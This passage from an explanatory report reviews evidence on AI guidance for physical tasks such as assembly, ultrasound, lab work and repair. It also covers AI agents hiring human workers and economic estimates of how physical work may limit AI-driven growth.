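The headset made people slower, and first attempts averaged 187 seconds with the AI and 106 without help. But dividing the time by the success rate gives about 270 seconds per success with the AI, 500 with paper and 530 unaided. The language model cost $0.002 per session, while the laptop and headset cost $9,019, so nearly all the cost was physical even before counting the person's time. With only 12 people, the percentages are rough. People also made almost as few errors per step with paper as with the AI, so the gap in success may depend on a few serious mistakes.

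In the assembly study, an assistant that gave feedback only after a mistake reduced the average number of mistakes to 1.95 but barely raised the success rate, to 50%. Constant feedback led to the fewest mistakes, but people took longer and found it more work than with the early warnings.

The ultrasound trial is the best evidence that an AI can teach a skill that is hard to convey in words. Both groups took the final test on a different make of scanner from the one they had borrowed, so the doctors who had practised with the software seem to have kept what they learned, though each had used it only about five times. An AI that watches and corrects a beginner's attempts can evidently shorten the practice needed for skills that can't be learned from a manual alone.

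Other ultrasound studies found mixed results for beginners. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, novices with AI guidance and experts each scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists reached similar conclusions from both sets of images. Almost every clip the software recorded automatically was good enough for diagnosis, compared with 40.5% of those the novices recorded manually. That gap may exaggerate the software's benefit if novices recorded manually mostly when the automatic system couldn't find a good view. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, found that experienced users got better images with AI, but found no improvement among 14 novices. They measured the immediate effect, so their novices didn't have two weeks to practise following the guidance.

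Hong and colleagues' trial is the largest and the least encouraging. Language models made no significant difference to how many people finished the main sequence or any single task. They did help people get started and get further, as the group with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though they dated from mid-2025 and later ones may make fewer such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching someone do the work apparently taught them more than reading a good answer.

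Repair work has less evidence behind it. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an AI agent talked 20 people through a repair that involved attaching crocodile clips, and 19 of them finished. The reported results don't include a group that tried without help, so the repair may have been easy. Advice can go badly wrong when it doesn't suit the person. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people who followed AI-rewritten manuals for assembling and troubleshooting products got fewer than half the steps right, and failures by the AI took up much of their time.

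### AI agents that hire people

Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery test, gave an AI agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco. The trade publication blooloop reports that Luna had a credit card, a phone number, an email address and a view through the security cameras. It chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Because it had no body, it needed people to work in the shop, so it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

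Two people therefore do the physical work in the shop. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company also signed the lease. Luna can direct physical work only because people have taken on the legal responsibilities.

Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says AI agents do best in simple businesses such as vending machines, and that cafés and shops are messier. When about 25 journalists sent requests to another of the company's agents, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the deadline. Luna's shop shows that an AI can hire people, but it doesn't show that the AI manages them well, because nobody has published a comparison with a similar shop under a human manager.

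RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people. Demand for them looks much smaller. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings on RentAHuman and a similar site in May 2026, all but one on RentAHuman. Of the 779 that offered a real task, 676 came from accounts labelled as human and only 72 from accounts labelled as agents or bots. About half the tasks required physical action, and about half had already been cancelled.

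Those labels come from users or the site, so a person may have written some of the listings labelled as agents', and vice versa. The listings also don't show whether anyone did the work. Employers who hire someone remotely need evidence that the job is done. In 37% of the 779 listings they asked for photographs, and in 31% for proof of identity.

### How much work can be done without hands

If AI eventually did everything a person can do from a computer, much paid work would remain. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used surveys of working conditions to judge which American occupations can be done remotely. They ruled out those that involve, for example, being outdoors every day or operating vehicles. They estimate that 37% of jobs, which pay 46% of all wages, can be done entirely from home. The share is lower in poorer countries.

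The 37% figure is only a rough guide to what AI could do without a body. It includes some remote jobs that depend on trust or legal responsibility, which people may not want to give to an AI. It also leaves out the thinking involved in many physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.

Economists disagree about how much physical work would hold back the rest. The answer depends on how easily more remote work can make up for a shortage of physical work. Suppose remote work has a weight of 0.46, physical work has 0.54, and the amount of physical work, P, stays at 1 while remote work, R, grows. Two standard formulas for total output are:

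fairly easy to substitute: output = R^0.46 × P^0.54

hard to substitute: output = 1 / (0.46/R + 0.54/P)

With ten times as much remote work, the first formula gives 2.9 times the output and the second gives 1.7 times. With 1,000 times as much, the first gives 24 times the output and the second gives 1.85 times, which is almost its ceiling. The second formula is also the one for speeding up the thinking part of a single job. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can limit growth in this way, even when everything else becomes very cheap.

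Forecasts differ even more than these formulas do. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14%, raising productivity by only about 0.66% in total. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that AI-directed labor would increase physical output tenfold. Acemoglu was considering the AI of 2024 and tasks that would be profitable to automate within a decade, while Davidson and Hadshar assume AI that surpasses people at all cognitive work. Much of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about how capable AI will be rather than about how hard physical work is to improve.

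Factories offer some direct evidence of physical bottlenecks. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied US manufacturers using census data from 2017 and 2021, before language models were common. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first. Half-finished goods piled up, and the factories bought robots and cut staff as they reorganized. Early adopters later grew faster on average, but that average includes only those that got through the initial losses, so it overstates what a factory could expect when it first adopted AI.
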